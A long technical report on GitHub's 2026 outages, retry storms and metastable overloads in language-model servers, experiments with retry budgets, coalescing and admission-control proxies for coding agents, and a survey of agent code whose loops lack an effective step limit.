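The breaker also has drawbacks. If a service is failing half of its calls, an open breaker also blocks the half that would have succeeded. A single successful test doesn't prove that the service can take full traffic again, especially with a backlog waiting. Programmers can reduce the risk of another overload by letting traffic return in stages, as GitHub's engineers did by hand.

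The breaker GitHub promised differs slightly from the standard design. It will throttle incoming Actions work when the database shows signs of stress, so it can act before many calls have failed and let some work continue. This should be faster than waiting for an engineer. But someone still has to choose how much work to admit, and on August 26 people watching the database set that limit too high.

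GitHub has also been testing ways to choose which work to refuse. In June, GitHub (2026) reported that it was trying out database load shedding on 5% of production traffic, dropping low-priority queries first. A separate overload protection for Git, the system that stores and tracks code, served 6.4% more traffic in August. It also cut the maximum delay by 78% and the 95th-percentile duration, which only the slowest 5% of operations exceed, by 24%. GitHub did not explain how it made the comparison, so it's hard to know how much of the gain to expect elsewhere.

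### Rate limits at the wrong scope

One of these protective measures helped cause an outage on April 9, 2026. Copilot's coding agent can run in GitHub's cloud, where it starts a new session for each task. That day, about 84% of requests to start a session stalled or failed. Waits peaked at 54 minutes, up from the usual 15 to 40 seconds, and the disruption delayed or stopped about 22,700 workflows.

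In its report for April, GitHub (2026) described a bug in its rate limiter. When one installation (one customer's connection to an app) reached the limit, the limiter blocked all users instead of just that installation. A client update had also multiplied requests to an internal address by three or four, which used up the limit sooner.

Such a mistake can block far more requests than the excess that triggered it. Suppose 1,000 installations are each allowed 100 requests a minute. One sends 150, and the other 999 send 20 each. A limiter that applies to each installation separately refuses 50 requests. If the limiter instead blocks every installation for a minute, it also refuses almost 20,000 requests from customers who were well under their limits.

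A second bug prolonged the outage and made it return in waves. After an internal service exceeded its API limit, a cache kept treating it as over the limit even once the limit had reset. The status post by GitHub (2026) applies the 84% figure to this second incident, from 16:05 to 20:36 UTC, but the monthly report applies it to four waves across the day, so the published figures don't show how much of the delay came from each bug. GitHub turned off the faulty cache and began using separate credentials for each installation so that the limiter could count each one on its own.

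GitHub had made a similar mistake before. On September 15, 2025, a partly deployed change to a global rate limiter blocked every request to most Copilot features for 25 minutes (GitHub, 2025). Users received 403 errors, the same response that engineers deliberately used in August 2026.

A limit can also apply too narrowly. On April 27, 2026, scrapers (programs that copy data in bulk) sent GitHub's search service requests from more than 600,000 internet addresses, in traffic designed to avoid the public API limits. These requests made up 30% of that day's searches but arrived within four hours. If ordinary searches were spread evenly over the day, the total load during those hours was about 3.6 times normal. For some kinds of search, up to 65% of requests failed. All the scrapers' requests carried matching information about the sender, so a limit based on that information might have caught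 them. GitHub's engineers noticed the scraping only after they had started work on the outage.

### How much of GitHub's growth comes from agents

In October 2025, GitHub started work on a plan to increase its capacity tenfold. By February 2026 it had decided to design for thirty times its current scale. In an April update on availability, GitHub (2026) called the rapid change in how people build software the "main driver", and dated a sharp acceleration in agents' work to the second half of December. The growth continued after that update:

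| Monthly activity | Peak in the April update | Level in the August update |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | 1.4 billion | 2.9 billion |
| Merged pull requests | 90 million | About 130 million |
| New projects | 20 million | About 24 million |

These totals include work by people, agents and other automated programs. GitHub's *Octoverse* (2026), the company's annual count of activity on the platform, provides more direct evidence. *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026) reports that agents drafted more than 40% of new pull requests in September, up from 17% in March. The number of pull requests that agents started rose about sixfold.

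Agents accounted for a little over half of the growth, by a rough estimate from those figures. If the 110 million agent pull requests in September were at least 40% of the total, the total was at most 275 million. March had a sixth as many agent pull requests, about 18 million, and they made up 17% of a total of about 108 million. Agents therefore added about 92 million of an increase of up to 167 million. Pull requests with no detected agent also grew, from about 90 million to as many as 165 million. Some of those may have come from agents too, because GitHub treats its detected figure as a minimum.

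Commits are less clear evidence. According to AI Focus' *damn claude, that's a lot of commits* (2026), weekly public commits rose from 27.7 million in late September 2025 to 57.8 million in mid-March 2026. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, accounted for 2.6 million of the March total, and all AI coding tools together for about 5%. Labeled AI commits explain only a small part of the doubling, but people can use agents without labeling their commits, and the count excludes private projects.

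The newest commit totals are also hard to compare with the earlier ones. Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code required extra 4 million CPU* gives 7.4 billion commits a month in late October, six times the figure a year earlier. *Octoverse* gives 34.3 billion for the year to September 30, an average of almost 2.9 billion a month. In Fedorov's figures, the monthly total reached that level only in August, so GitHub probably counted commits differently in the two series. Comparing 7.4 billion with August's 2.9 billion would exaggerate autumn's growth.

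GitHub's spending suggests it expects agents to keep adding load. By late October it had added 4 million processor cores and 160 petabytes of storage that year. *Inside GitHub's new Git storage architecture* (Raman and Celenza, 2026) describes a system built to let thousands of agents upload changes to a single project at once.

### Agents' work, agent loops and client bugs

Growth in legitimate work by agents probably contributed to the August outages by using up spare capacity, so that a routine software update or a burst of events was enough to overload a service. For August 26, GitHub wrote that shared infrastructure had not kept up with the growth of Actions. The link to August 17 is less direct because GitHub did not publish who sent that day's peak traffic. Scrapers were also attacking its download service, which made the recovery harder.

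Growth alone doesn't explain why GitHub coped so badly. Gergely, in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, estimated that load had grown about 3.5 times in the two years to April. He noted that GitLab, Bitbucket and other companies were having fewer outages, and that by July 2025 Google was already preparing for ten times as much code. GitHub was also moving to Microsoft's Azure cloud, and many of its systems were more than ten years old. His comparison assumes that GitHub's competitors grew at a similar rate, and he gave no figures for that, but it is still a good reason to doubt that agents made the outages unavoidable.

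The evidence for ordinary software bugs is much stronger. GitHub identified the retry loop in VS Code, the runners that kept trying to take revoked jobs, and the client update that used up a rate limit in April. In the first two cases, prewritten code repeated the attempts. Some of the people running VS Code on August 17 were probably using agents, but the retry loop didn't need a model to request another access token.

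GitHub did not name an agent stuck in a loop as a cause of any of these incidents. That is only weak evidence that such loops played no part, because counts of commits and jobs don't show whether the work was useful. If an agent uploads 50 failed fixes for the same test, it can add 50 commits and set off 50 automated test runs, all of which would appear in GitHub's figures as growth.

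## Two experiments with retries against language-model servers

Nobody knows exactly how much of GitHub's August 17 outage was due to retries, because GitHub could not rerun the day without them. In 2026, two groups of researchers did compare runs with and without retries, one on a real language-model server and the other mostly on a simulated one. Their results seem to conflict. Retries kept the real server from recovering for as long as the researchers measured, but in the simulation they did more than anything else to keep coding agents running.

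### How an overload outlasts its cause

*Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) gave a common name to outages that engineers had been calling retry storms, death spirals or persistent congestion. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) explained the idea in more detail. A system is stable if its load is low enough for it to recover from a temporary overload by itself. At a higher load it is vulnerable, which means it still handles everything that arrives, but a large enough shock can cause a metastable failure, the kind of self-sustaining overload that AWS and GitHub had. A metastable failure requires both a trigger, such as a burst of traffic, and a sustaining effect, such as retries.

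Companies often choose to run vulnerable systems because they're cheaper. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a database can answer 300 requests a second. Its operator adds a cache that answers 90% of requests, so the system can serve 3,000 a second. If the cache fails at that load, the database receives ten times as many requests as it can handle.

Retries can keep a single server backlogged after a spike in load ends. In a simulation from *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025), clients retried any request that took longer than nine seconds. A short spike filled the queue with about 100 requests, and the queue had not emptied ten minutes after the load went back down.

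Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports and studied 22 metastable failures at 11 organizations. Retries sustained more than half of these failures. Engineers directly throttled or dropped work in over 55% of cases. The researchers may have raised that figure by looking for heavy load shedding as one sign of a metastable failure. Brooker (2021) thought Bronson and colleagues had overstated the novelty of the idea of metastable failures, because people in control engineering, health care and operations research already knew such failures well.

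### A two-minute surge on a real engine

In *Cancellation Is Not Enough*, Zhang and Wang (2026) overloaded vLLM, an open-source engine for running language models, to see whether it would recover. They used one Nvidia H100 data-center chip and three open models: Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each call had a prompt of about 12,000 random tokens and typically asked for a 300-token reply.

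They first measured the engine's capacity, which was 2.78 calls a second for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Then they sent calls at 0.6 times capacity for two minutes, at 2.7 times capacity for a surge of 107 seconds, and at 0.6 times again for 12 minutes. The client waited up to 120 seconds for a complete answer to each attempt. If none arrived, it closed the connection, paused for up to three seconds and sent the same call again, up to three times.

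During the surge, the engine could complete only 1 of every 2.7 calls' worth of work that arrived, so unfinished work built up at 1.7 times capacity. After 107 seconds, the backlog would take the engine about 182 seconds to clear at full speed. Calls at the back of that queue could not get an answer within 120 seconds. Without retries the backlog would still clear, because normal traffic leaves 0.4 of capacity free, and 182 ÷ 0.4 is about 455 seconds. But if every attempt times out and the client makes all four, normal traffic grows to

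0.6 × 4 = 2.4 times capacity.

The queue then stays full, and the attempts keep timing out. By the same arithmetic, an engine whose clients make up to four attempts is vulnerable whenever its normal load is above a quarter of capacity. Below that, the engine could handle all four attempts at every call.

The measured results were close to this prediction. With retries on, vLLM accepted 2.33 to 2.47 times as much work as it could complete. Zhang and Wang also tested cancellation, which tells the engine to abandon an attempt when the client closes the connection. The table covers calls to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that arrived in the 12 minutes after the surge, and counts a call as answered if the complete reply came within 14 minutes.

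| Retries | Cancellation | Calls answered | Time to recover after the surge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | 72–75% | 8–9 minutes |
| Off | On | 89–91% | 6 minutes |
| On | Off | None | More than 12 minutes |
| On | On | 13–15% | More than 12 minutes |

The other two models also recovered only with retries off. With both retries and cancellation on, they answered 28–38% of calls.

### Why cancellation was not enough

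Without cancellation, the engine completed work at 95–98% of its capacity, but it was generating replies for clients that had already left. Cancelling that work helped when clients never retried. With retries on, however, the engine abandoned attempts within half a second of the client leaving, and then completed work at less than 1% of capacity.

Zhang and Wang traced each attempt through the engine and found that attempts reached the front of the queue just as their two-minute time limit was running out, because vLLM took them in order of arrival and the queue held about two minutes' worth. The retries that vLLM did start typically had less than half a second left. A reply took about 4.5 seconds even on a quiet engine, so vLLM started processing the prompt and then had to abandon it. The client then sent the call again, and the new attempt went to the back of the queue.

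Prompts from attempts that vLLM later abandoned made up 79–85% of the prompt tokens it processed. vLLM could not stop all of this work in time, because a quarter to a half of it was already running on the chip when the cancellation came. Splitting the work into smaller steps reduced that waste and raised the share of answered calls from about 15% to 23%, but vLLM still did not recover. Caching did not help the retries much, because they reused only the 2,000 tokens that all the prompts had in common.

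Zhang and Wang say their traces are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it. Another of their tests supports it. They limited the engine to 100 outstanding attempts and queued the rest in a proxy, a program that sits between clients and server. With cancellation on and the proxy serving attempts in order of arrival, the engine didn't recover. It did recover when the proxy served the newest attempts first once more than 50 were waiting, presumably because new attempts had enough time left to finish.

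The overload was also hard to see from vLLM's own figures. Its main count of prompt tokens includes a prompt only after the model has produced the first token of the reply, so it leaves out prompts that the engine abandons earlier. Over a whole run, the count missed a third to a half of the prompt tokens processed. In the last four minutes, with vLLM's default step size, it missed 86–94%. Software that used this count to decide when to add servers would have registered falling demand.

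### Budgets, coalescing and the calls they lose

The usual retry budget comes from *Handling Overload*, another chapter of Google's reliability book. A client makes at most three attempts at any request, and it retries only while retries are below 10% of its traffic. If a service is rejecting most requests, the three-attempt limit alone would let traffic grow almost threefold. Adding the 10% limit keeps traffic to about 1.1 times its normal level. In Zhang and Wang's setting, that would reduce the load from 2.4 times capacity to 0.66 times.

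They put such a budget in the proxy, which refused any retry that would take retries above 10% of first attempts over the past minute. The proxy told the client how long to wait before trying again, and the client gave up if the wait was more than two minutes. With the budget in place, the proxy refused about 94% of retries, and all three models recovered.

With coalescing, when the client resends a call, the proxy checks whether the engine is still working on an earlier attempt. If so, the proxy attaches the retry to that work and passes on the reply, including any text already produced. The engine therefore does the work once, however many times the client retries. Coalescing also restored service on all three models.

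The two remedies lost different calls. The table again gives results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with retries on. "Later calls" are those that arrived at least two minutes after the surge ended.

| Control | Later calls answered within 2 minutes | Surge calls answered within 14 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 51–53% |
| Retry budget | 78–82% | 51–54% |
| Coalescing | 83–90% | 100% |
| Retry budget with cancellation | 99% | 51–53% |
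| Coalescing with delayed cancellation | 89% | 100% |

The budget helped the calls that came after the surge but did almost nothing for those during it, when nearly half of about 800 calls never got an answer. With coalescing, all of them got answers, though nearly half of the answers took more than two minutes. A chat website might reasonably prefer to lose those slow calls, since its users may have left, but an agent halfway through a long task usually needs the answer even if it is late.

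Coalescing and cancellation can also interfere with each other. When vLLM abandoned work as soon as a client left, the next retry had nothing to join, and the engine did not recover. Delaying cancellation by ten seconds solved this, because clients always retried within three. The proxy therefore never cancelled anything, so the test doesn't show what happens when clients leave for good.

Capping the queue inside vLLM at 100 attempts gave the fastest recovery possible under the researchers' definition, but only 41% of the surge calls got an answer, fewer than with no control. Clients used up their four attempts on quick refusals while the queue was still full. A cap of 338, about two minutes of work, restored service in only half of the runs.

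Across all the tests, runs recovered only when the proxy was creating less new work than the engine could complete. This was not always enough, since one run at 0.98 of capacity did not recover.

### How far the result carries

The evidence comes from one version of vLLM on one type of chip, with models far smaller than the ones that run most commercial agents. Zhang and Wang ran most conditions two to four times. The results also depend heavily on the client's 120-second limit. OpenAI's Python library waits ten minutes by default, restarts that timer whenever more text arrives, and retries twice. Zhang and Wang estimate that with a ten-minute limit, the server would need a backlog of about ten minutes before the same loop could start.

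Coalescing is also difficult in practice because the proxy has to identify two attempts as part of the same call. OpenAI's library did not send an identifier that would show this, although a programmer can add one. If an agent's program rebuilds the prompt before it tries again, or the model rewords its request, the new attempt has no matching work to join.

The prompts were unrelated to each other, whereas an agent resends a growing conversation. Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Cache Pressure Becomes a Trap*, tested this resending by replaying 216 recorded agent sessions on another engine, SGLang. New sessions normally arrived at 3.3 a minute, and the engine had plenty of spare capacity. The researchers then doubled the rate for ten minutes. Over the following hour, the engine's useful output was 17 sessions, compared with 138 in a run without the surge.

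A shortage of cache space, rather than retries, sustained this failure. An engine can answer an agent's next call with little computation if it still has the earlier part of the conversation in its cache. The surge brought in more conversations than the cache could hold, so the engine discarded some and had to process them again when the agents returned. That slowed every call. Because sessions then took longer to finish while new ones kept arriving, even more conversations competed for the cache. The share of prompt text found in the cache fell from 95% to 27%.

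In a separate test with a burst of short sessions, the researchers ended all the extra sessions when the burst stopped, and service returned within two minutes. When they let the extra sessions finish, the engine was still getting worse an hour later. A smaller surge, of 33%, caused no lasting harm.

Limiting retries would not have prevented the failure. An agent stuck in a loop keeps a long conversation active, so it could plausibly add to this pressure even if every call succeeds. Lu and colleagues didn't test loops, though, and the sessions they recorded were ordinary tasks. Their remedy limits how many sessions can start, based on a prediction of how large each conversation will become, and rejects some if demand stays too high. On real hardware, a simpler version without the predictions delivered 1.2 to 1.7 times the useful output of the best alternative.

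### Eleven agents on one key

In *HIVEMIND* (2026), Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues report starting 11 Claude Code agents at once on April 15, 2026, to write test scripts for security flaws. All 11 shared one Anthropic access key and one network proxy. Three died from connection errors after using about 45,000 tokens each, and the other eight finished. The researchers argue that all 11 would have succeeded if they had started five seconds apart, but they did not test this. The errors were two dropped connections and a gateway failure. None was a 429, the code services use for a rate limit, so the shared proxy could have been at fault instead of Anthropic's limits.

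Their response was HiveMind, a proxy through which all the agents on a machine send their requests. It uses admission control, which means that it starts a request only when the number in progress is below a limit and makes the others wait.

HiveMind adjusts the limit by additive increase and multiplicative decrease, the rule that TCP uses to control how much data a sender has in transit:

- If replies are fast enough on average, new limit = old limit + 0.5, up to a maximum.
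- If replies are too slow, or a request fails, new limit = old limit × 0.5, down to a minimum.

One error cuts a limit of eight to four, and the proxy then needs eight good readings to return to eight. Raising the limit slowly makes sense because the proxy can't measure the provider's spare capacity directly and has to find it by trial. HiveMind also tracks rate limits, retries failed requests with backoff and jitter, caps each agent's tokens and includes a circuit breaker.

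Other systems use the same rule with different signals. *NeMo Data Designer* (2026) describes software that generates synthetic data with language models. The software adjusts the number of simultaneous calls below a fixed ceiling and handles rate-limit errors separately from ordinary retries. *CONCUR* (2026) applies the rule to the number of agents, raising it slowly while the engine's cache has room and cutting it sharply when the cache starts to thrash. A fixed number would not work as well because the agents' conversations grow, so a number that is safe at the start may overfill the cache later.

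### What kept the simulated agents alive

Agyemang and colleagues tested HiveMind mainly against a simulated provider. With five agents, none failed, whether or not they used HiveMind. In the six scenarios with 10 to 50 agents, 73–100% of agents failed when they connected directly, compared with 0–18% through HiveMind. Agents using HiveMind took longer to finish because many requests had to wait their turn.

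They then switched off parts of HiveMind in a scenario with 11 agents, a limit of 60 requests a minute and a 13% chance of a random fault on each request.

| Configuration | Agents that failed, out of 11 |
|---|---|
| Everything on | 0 |
| No admission control | 0 |
| No rate-limit tracking | 0 |
| No adaptive limit | 1 |
| No retries | 7 |
| Admission control only | 9 |

Limiting concurrency alone left 81.8% of agents failing, slightly more than the eight out of 11 that failed with no proxy at all. If each request takes two seconds, five agents working at once can still send 150 requests a minute, well above a limit of 60. Limiting concurrency also doesn't address random faults.

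Small differences in the table mean little, because with everything on, two agents failed in the same scenario in the main comparison and none failed here. The gap between seven failures and none is large enough to take seriously, but the design of the simulation explains much of it. A simulated agent fails at the first error that the proxy doesn't handle. Suppose an agent makes ten requests, each with a 13% chance of failing. Without retries, it has a 25% chance of finishing (0.87¹⁰), even if it is the only agent running. If the proxy retries each request up to three times, the chance that all four attempts fail is about 0.03%, and the agent finishes more than 99% of the time. Almost any retry policy would look good against a baseline with no retries. Real agents often have retries in their client library, so HiveMind would probably help them less.

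The researchers also ran ten agents against two real model servers on a local machine. No agent failed in the reported comparisons, with or without HiveMind, because both servers queued the extra requests. The proxy added less than three milliseconds to a request, but these tests could not show that it prevents failures.

### When another attempt is worth making

The two experiments' results conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments model different kinds of failure. In HiveMind's simulation, each attempt has an 87% chance of avoiding a random fault, even if the previous attempt hit one. After Zhang and Wang's surge, a retry joined the same overfull queue that had made the previous attempt fail, so it was likely to fail too, and it made the queue longer.

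Zhang and Wang also produced both outcomes on the same engine by changing the size of the surge. At 1.5 times capacity, the surge left about 54 seconds of backlog, well under the client's two-minute limit. All three models answered every later call and recovered equally fast with retries on or off. At twice capacity, the backlog was about 107 seconds. With retries on, two of the models answered every later call, compared with 97–98% with retries off, but took eight or nine minutes to recover instead of six. The third did not recover with retries on. At 2.7 times capacity, retries prevented all three from recovering. Each result comes from a single run, so the exact boundary is uncertain, but the pattern fits the arithmetic. Retries were harmless or slightly useful when the engine could clear its backlog before clients gave up, and destructive when it couldn't.

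A rate limit that delays one client briefly may delay a large group much longer. In *ContinuityBench* (2026), a study of switching between model providers, 100 requests moved at once to a backup provider with a strict limit, for example 15 requests a minute. Each rejected request waited exactly two seconds and tried again, producing as many as 3,000 attempts a minute, and the limit stayed in force. Adding jitter let the limit reset. Even with perfect spacing, 100 requests at 15 a minute take almost seven minutes, so a client that gives up after two minutes would still fail most of the time.

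HiveMind's central queue avoids such a stampede because all the agents' retries pass through it. However, HiveMind retries failed requests without reporting the errors to the agent, so those requests take longer. If the agent's own library has a timeout, it may resend the request while HiveMind is still retrying the earlier copy. That would bring back the multiplication of retries between layers.

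### Budgets that adjust themselves

A fixed retry budget of 10% stays the same on a quiet day and during an outage. Several recent designs try to distinguish between these conditions.

Mehan and Saluja propose a budget that follows roughly the same rule as HiveMind's limit. The budget starts at 20% of normal load, and the software adjusts it every second. It halves the budget if more than 30% of recent requests have failed or the service has reported an overload, and adds ten percentage points, up to the original 20%, if fewer than 5% have failed. In an outage, the budget falls from 20% to 2.5% in three seconds. Services also pass the overload warning up the chain of callers, so a program can stop retrying before its own requests start to fail.

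In their harshest simulation, 54.9% of requests succeeded with this budget, half a percentage point less than with no retries. The budget removed nearly all the harm that ordinary retries had caused, but it didn't beat never retrying in any of their three scenarios. All three involved lasting failures, so retries had little opportunity to help. A circuit breaker did about as well and has fewer settings to get wrong. Mehan and Saluja argue for the budget on the grounds that it reduces retries gradually, while a breaker cuts off all traffic and may repeatedly switch on and off.

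In *RetryGuard*, Tavori, Bremler-Barr and colleagues (2025) turn retries off completely when rejections stay high for a set time. First attempts still go through, whereas an open circuit breaker blocks them too. They tested this on real AWS services by sending a database more traffic than it could handle while it was still adding capacity. The default policy of AWS's Python library made 2.09 retries per request and cost about ten times as much as RetryGuard, which made 0.05. Backoff with jitter cost 3.3 times as much as RetryGuard, and AWS's adaptive policy cost 1.7 times as much. About a fifth of requests failed under every policy, so the extra retries did almost nothing to reduce failures. RetryGuard can also react too quickly, and with shorter waiting times it raised the share of requests rejected under normal load from 1% to 5.3%.

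Another approach gives some requests more retries than others. *Prioritizing Microservice Requests via Retries* (2026) analyzes a system in which each priority level has its own cap on retries. If half of all attempts fail, a request allowed one retry succeeds 75% of the time, and a request allowed three succeeds 94%. The calculation assumes that a retry is as likely to succeed as a first attempt. The researchers expect this when the wait between attempts is long compared with the time the service needs. The assumption would not hold for Zhang and Wang's clients, which waited at most three seconds before joining a two-minute queue. Zhang and Wang also describe Arolla, a system due for publication in 2027. Its proxy draws retries from a shared allowance and tightens the allowance as the service gets worse.

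None of these tests used a language-model engine, and adapting the designs to one might take some work. For example, Mehan and Saluja's overload warning depends partly on a queue being 80% full, but vLLM had no limit on its queue in most of Zhang and Wang's runs. The designs also refuse retries without saving the work already under way. Zhang and Wang's evidence suggests this could restore service for new calls but still lose many of the calls from the surge.

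Agents create another difficulty because a request that the model rewords after an error looks like a first attempt. RetryGuard would let it through, and a retry budget set as a percentage of first attempts would allow slightly more retries because of it.

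## A survey of agent code: loops with no effective limit

An agent program can limit the total steps in a run as well as its retries. A step limit counts reworded requests, which a retry budget would miss. Most software for building agents offers a step limit, but programmers can leave it out, switch it off or put it in the wrong place. Hou and colleagues scanned 6,549 public agent projects for such mistakes and confirmed 68 loops with no effective limit in 47 projects.

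They define an infinite agentic loop as a failure in which a feedback path keeps triggering model calls, tool calls, other agents or workflow steps without an effective stopping condition. A feedback path is a route by which the result of one step leads back to an earlier step. "Infinite" means that nothing guarantees the loop will end, though it may stop after two rounds because the model happens to give a final answer.

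The researchers argue that an agent's loop differs from an ordinary programming loop, which a programmer can usually find, with its exit condition, in a few lines of code. In an agent, part of the loop may sit inside a framework (ready-made code for building agents). The programmer registers a tool in one file, and the framework runs it from somewhere else when the model's output calls for it. Whether the loop continues can depend on the model's text, a tool's result or an error, none of which the programmer knows in advance. Outsiders can influence all three, for example by writing a bug report that leads the agent to repeat a step.

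### The loop in bisheng

The main example comes from bisheng, an open-source project. Its code includes a wrapper, a layer that passes requests to models from the Chinese company Moonshot. The wrapper works as follows:

1. It sends the conversation to the model.
2. It reads the finish reason, a label on the reply that gives the reason the model stopped writing.
3. If the model asked for a web search, the wrapper adds the request and a tool message to the conversation.
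4. If the finish reason is a request for tools, or is missing, the wrapper goes back to the first step.

Only the model's output can end this loop. The wrapper has no maximum number of calls and no timeout, and each search makes the next prompt longer.

The code has a break statement, but it exits only the inner loop, which goes through the model's tool calls. If the model's first tool call is for anything other than a web search, the wrapper adds nothing to the conversation and sends the same text again. The model might respond differently the second time, but nothing in its context has changed to make that likely.

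The repetition happens inside the wrapper, so an agent that uses it could record one model call while the wrapper makes fifty. A step limit on the agent would count those fifty calls as one step.

### How the scanner checks a limit

The researchers' scanner reads a project's Python code without running it. It draws a graph whose points are loops, model calls, tool calls and additions to the conversation, with an arrow from each point to whatever can run next. Built-in rules for eight frameworks let it add arrows that the project's own code doesn't show. It then looks for cycles by finding groups of points in which a path leads from every point to every other. At this stage it ignores exits and limits because it is only looking for what can repeat.

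Next it drops cycles that use few resources or are normally harmless, such as code that fetches results page by page. For each remaining cycle, it identifies what controls whether the cycle continues and checks whether a limit applies to the entire cycle.

Suppose one agent writes a report in at most ten turns, and a second agent checks it and sends it back if it is not good enough. The ten-turn limit starts again with each new draft. After 100 rejections, the writer may have taken 1,000 turns without exceeding its limit. A limit of five drafts on the outer loop would stop the writer after at most 50 turns. Nested step limits multiply, as retries do across several layers of software, and if one layer has no limit, the total has none either.

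The scan produced 340 candidates in 264 projects. A language model, GPT-5.5, then discarded those it classified as harmless, which left 74 alerts. Two of the researchers reviewed each alert and confirmed 68. The other six were real cycles with limits that the scanner had missed, such as a counter outside the loop.

### What the 68 loops do

| Pattern | Failures | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Retries with no limit | 17 | 10 |
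| Tool-call loops with no limit | 16 | 11 |
| Conversations between agents with no turn limit | 14 | 13 |
| Workflow cycles with no effective limit | 9 | 8 |
| Messages that re-enter the agent with no limit | 7 | 2 |
| Loops through running, delegating to or evaluating agents | 5 | 4 |

In the retry group, a project called LiteRAG asks a model for a plan and keeps asking until the program can parse the reply. It discards the parsing errors, so nobody learns that anything is wrong. An assistant published by Nvidia has a similar fault in its tool-call loop. If the model returns neither text nor a tool call, the program adds the line "Respond with a real output" to the conversation and tries again, with no limit on the number of attempts.

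Such loops are easy to miss in testing. If a model produces a valid plan 90% of the time and each attempt is independent, five failures in a row happen once in 100,000 requests. But one unusual question might lead the model to produce an invalid plan every time, so the loop never ends. A limit of five attempts would stop that run and would almost never interrupt an ordinary one. As in the overload Zhang and Wang describe, retrying fails because the cause persists, but here the cause can be the prompt itself rather than an overloaded server.

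The researchers judged that 65 of the 68 failures could run up bills and tie up a model service, while only five could exhaust an outside tool's rate limit. They based these judgments on the code and did not measure any damage. If they are right, the failures would usually harm whoever pays for the agent, not everyone who shares a server.

The evidence that these loops are a new kind of fault is mixed. Without its rules for frameworks, the scanner still found 61 of the 68 failures, though it also raised 215 false alarms. The examples from bisheng, LiteRAG and Nvidia are all plain Python "while" loops. They differ from ordinary loops mostly because their exits depend on a model's output.

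### How to read 47 out of 6,549

The 47 projects are 0.7% of those scanned. This figure doesn't measure how many agents get stuck, or even how many could. The scan covered public Python projects with at least one star on GitHub, and left out tutorials and the frameworks themselves. Private commercial agents may have better or worse limits.

The researchers also excluded loops that make no progress but stay within a limit. An agent that repeats one useless search 999 times under a limit of 1,000 would not count, although its owner would call it a runaway loop. Detecting such repetition requires watching the agent as it runs.

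The scanner also missed some structural faults. When the researchers compared it with two methods that relied on a language model, they confirmed seven failures it had missed. The comparison covered only the 264 projects where the scanner had already found candidates, so it provides little evidence about the other 6,285. They describe reviewing the 74 alerts by hand but not the 266 candidates that GPT-5.5 discarded, some of which may have been real failures. When they repeated the whole process, the second and third runs found 64 and 60 of the 68 failures. Still, even if every candidate had been a real failure, only 4% of projects would have been affected.

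The count could also be too high. LangGraph, a framework for building agents as graphs, accounts for 23 of the failures, yet it stops a run after 25 steps by default. The scanner is supposed to accept a framework's default as a limit. That default would not stop a loop inside a single step, and the code of Nvidia's assistant has the form of such a step. But Hou and colleagues do not explain all 23 cases, and if reviewers overlooked the default in some of them, those loops would eventually stop.

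Counting limits in configuration files would make the problem look far worse, but a missing limit there doesn't prove that an agent can run forever. *λ_A* (2026), a paper that checks agent configurations with methods from programming-language theory, found an iteration limit in only 86 (13%) of 663 configurations from GitHub. It also identified five other ways in which frameworks end a run, some of them in code outside the configuration file. The paper does treat a group chat as unbounded if it has no turn limit, round limit or message that ends it.

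### What the frameworks count

In the Agents SDK, OpenAI's kit for building agents, a run that exceeds its turn limit ends with an error, according to OpenAI's *Running agents*. The default limit is ten turns in the copy of the documentation published by Tessl. LangChain's LangGraph has a default limit of 25 in both its JavaScript edition, according to *Graph API overview*, and its Python edition, according to *recursion_limit*. Deep Agents, LangChain's kit for longer tasks, sets the limit at 10,000, according to a forum answer in *How much can I customize LLM calls in createDeepAgent()?*.

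| Software | What the limit counts | Default |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Turns | 10 |
| LangGraph | Super-steps | 25 |
| Deep Agents | Super-steps | 10,000 |
| Anthropic's agent kit | Turns that use tools | None |

These defaults can change. In March 2026, LangChain changed the recursion limit in its ready-made agent builder, but its release notes give no figure.

A super-step is one round in which LangGraph runs every part of the graph that is ready. A model call takes one super-step, and so does a batch of tool calls that run at the same time. In *What does recursionLimit actually count in createAgent?* on LangChain's forum, nirgi described a run with 17 model calls and 60 tool calls that finished under a `recursionLimit` of 50. Another user worked out from the source code that a basic agent with N model calls uses 2N super-steps, so this run had used about 34.

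By that formula, the default of 25 allows 12 model calls. Some add-ons use an extra super-step before each model call, and adding one of them cuts the allowance to eight. Adding a feature could therefore make a working agent fail even if the limit stays the same. The limit also doesn't cap tool calls, since an agent can send a hundred requests to the same service in one super-step. LangChain has separate limits that cap model calls and tool calls directly.

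### How a limit ends up not limiting

A programmer who doesn't set a limit depends on the framework's default, if it has one. Conversations in AutoGen, a Microsoft framework for agents that talk to each other, often end when a message contains an agreed phrase. If no agent produces the phrase and nobody has set a turn limit, the conversation can continue indefinitely.

Programmers can also switch a limit off. In 2026, OpenAI added a setting that removes the turn limit. Perhaps more often, programmers raise a limit until the error goes away. In *How to set recursion_limit for create_agent (v1)?*, UK59 ran into an error message that included advice to increase the limit. LangChain's *GRAPH_RECURSION_LIMIT* warns that the error often means an infinite loop, but adds that complex graphs can reach the default limit in normal use and shows how to set a limit of 1,000. That would allow a basic agent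 500 model calls. In the earlier example, 500 calls cost $1,038 without caching.

The limit set in the code may not be the one that applies when the program runs. In *Increasing recursion limit on deployment*, rkauf set a limit of 100, which worked on a local machine, but the deployed program still stopped at 25. If the deployed limit had instead been higher than the one in the code, the program could have run longer than intended, and the programmer might not have noticed until the bill arrived.

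A limit can also work as intended and still not stop a loop, because code outside the limit restarts the work. In *Gracefully handling GraphRecursionError from subgraphs so the parent agent can retry*, a programmer whose sub-agent kept reaching its limit asked how the main agent could retry it. If each agent may make 12 model calls per run, and the main agent restarts the sub-agent after each of its own calls, the sub-agent can make 144 calls in total. If the main agent has no limit, that total has no limit either. Retrying also helps only when the failure is temporary, and a task that needs 40 steps will fail every time under a limit of 25. The programmer in *MaxTurnsExceeded error during agent tool execution* caught the error, tried one more round and got the same error.

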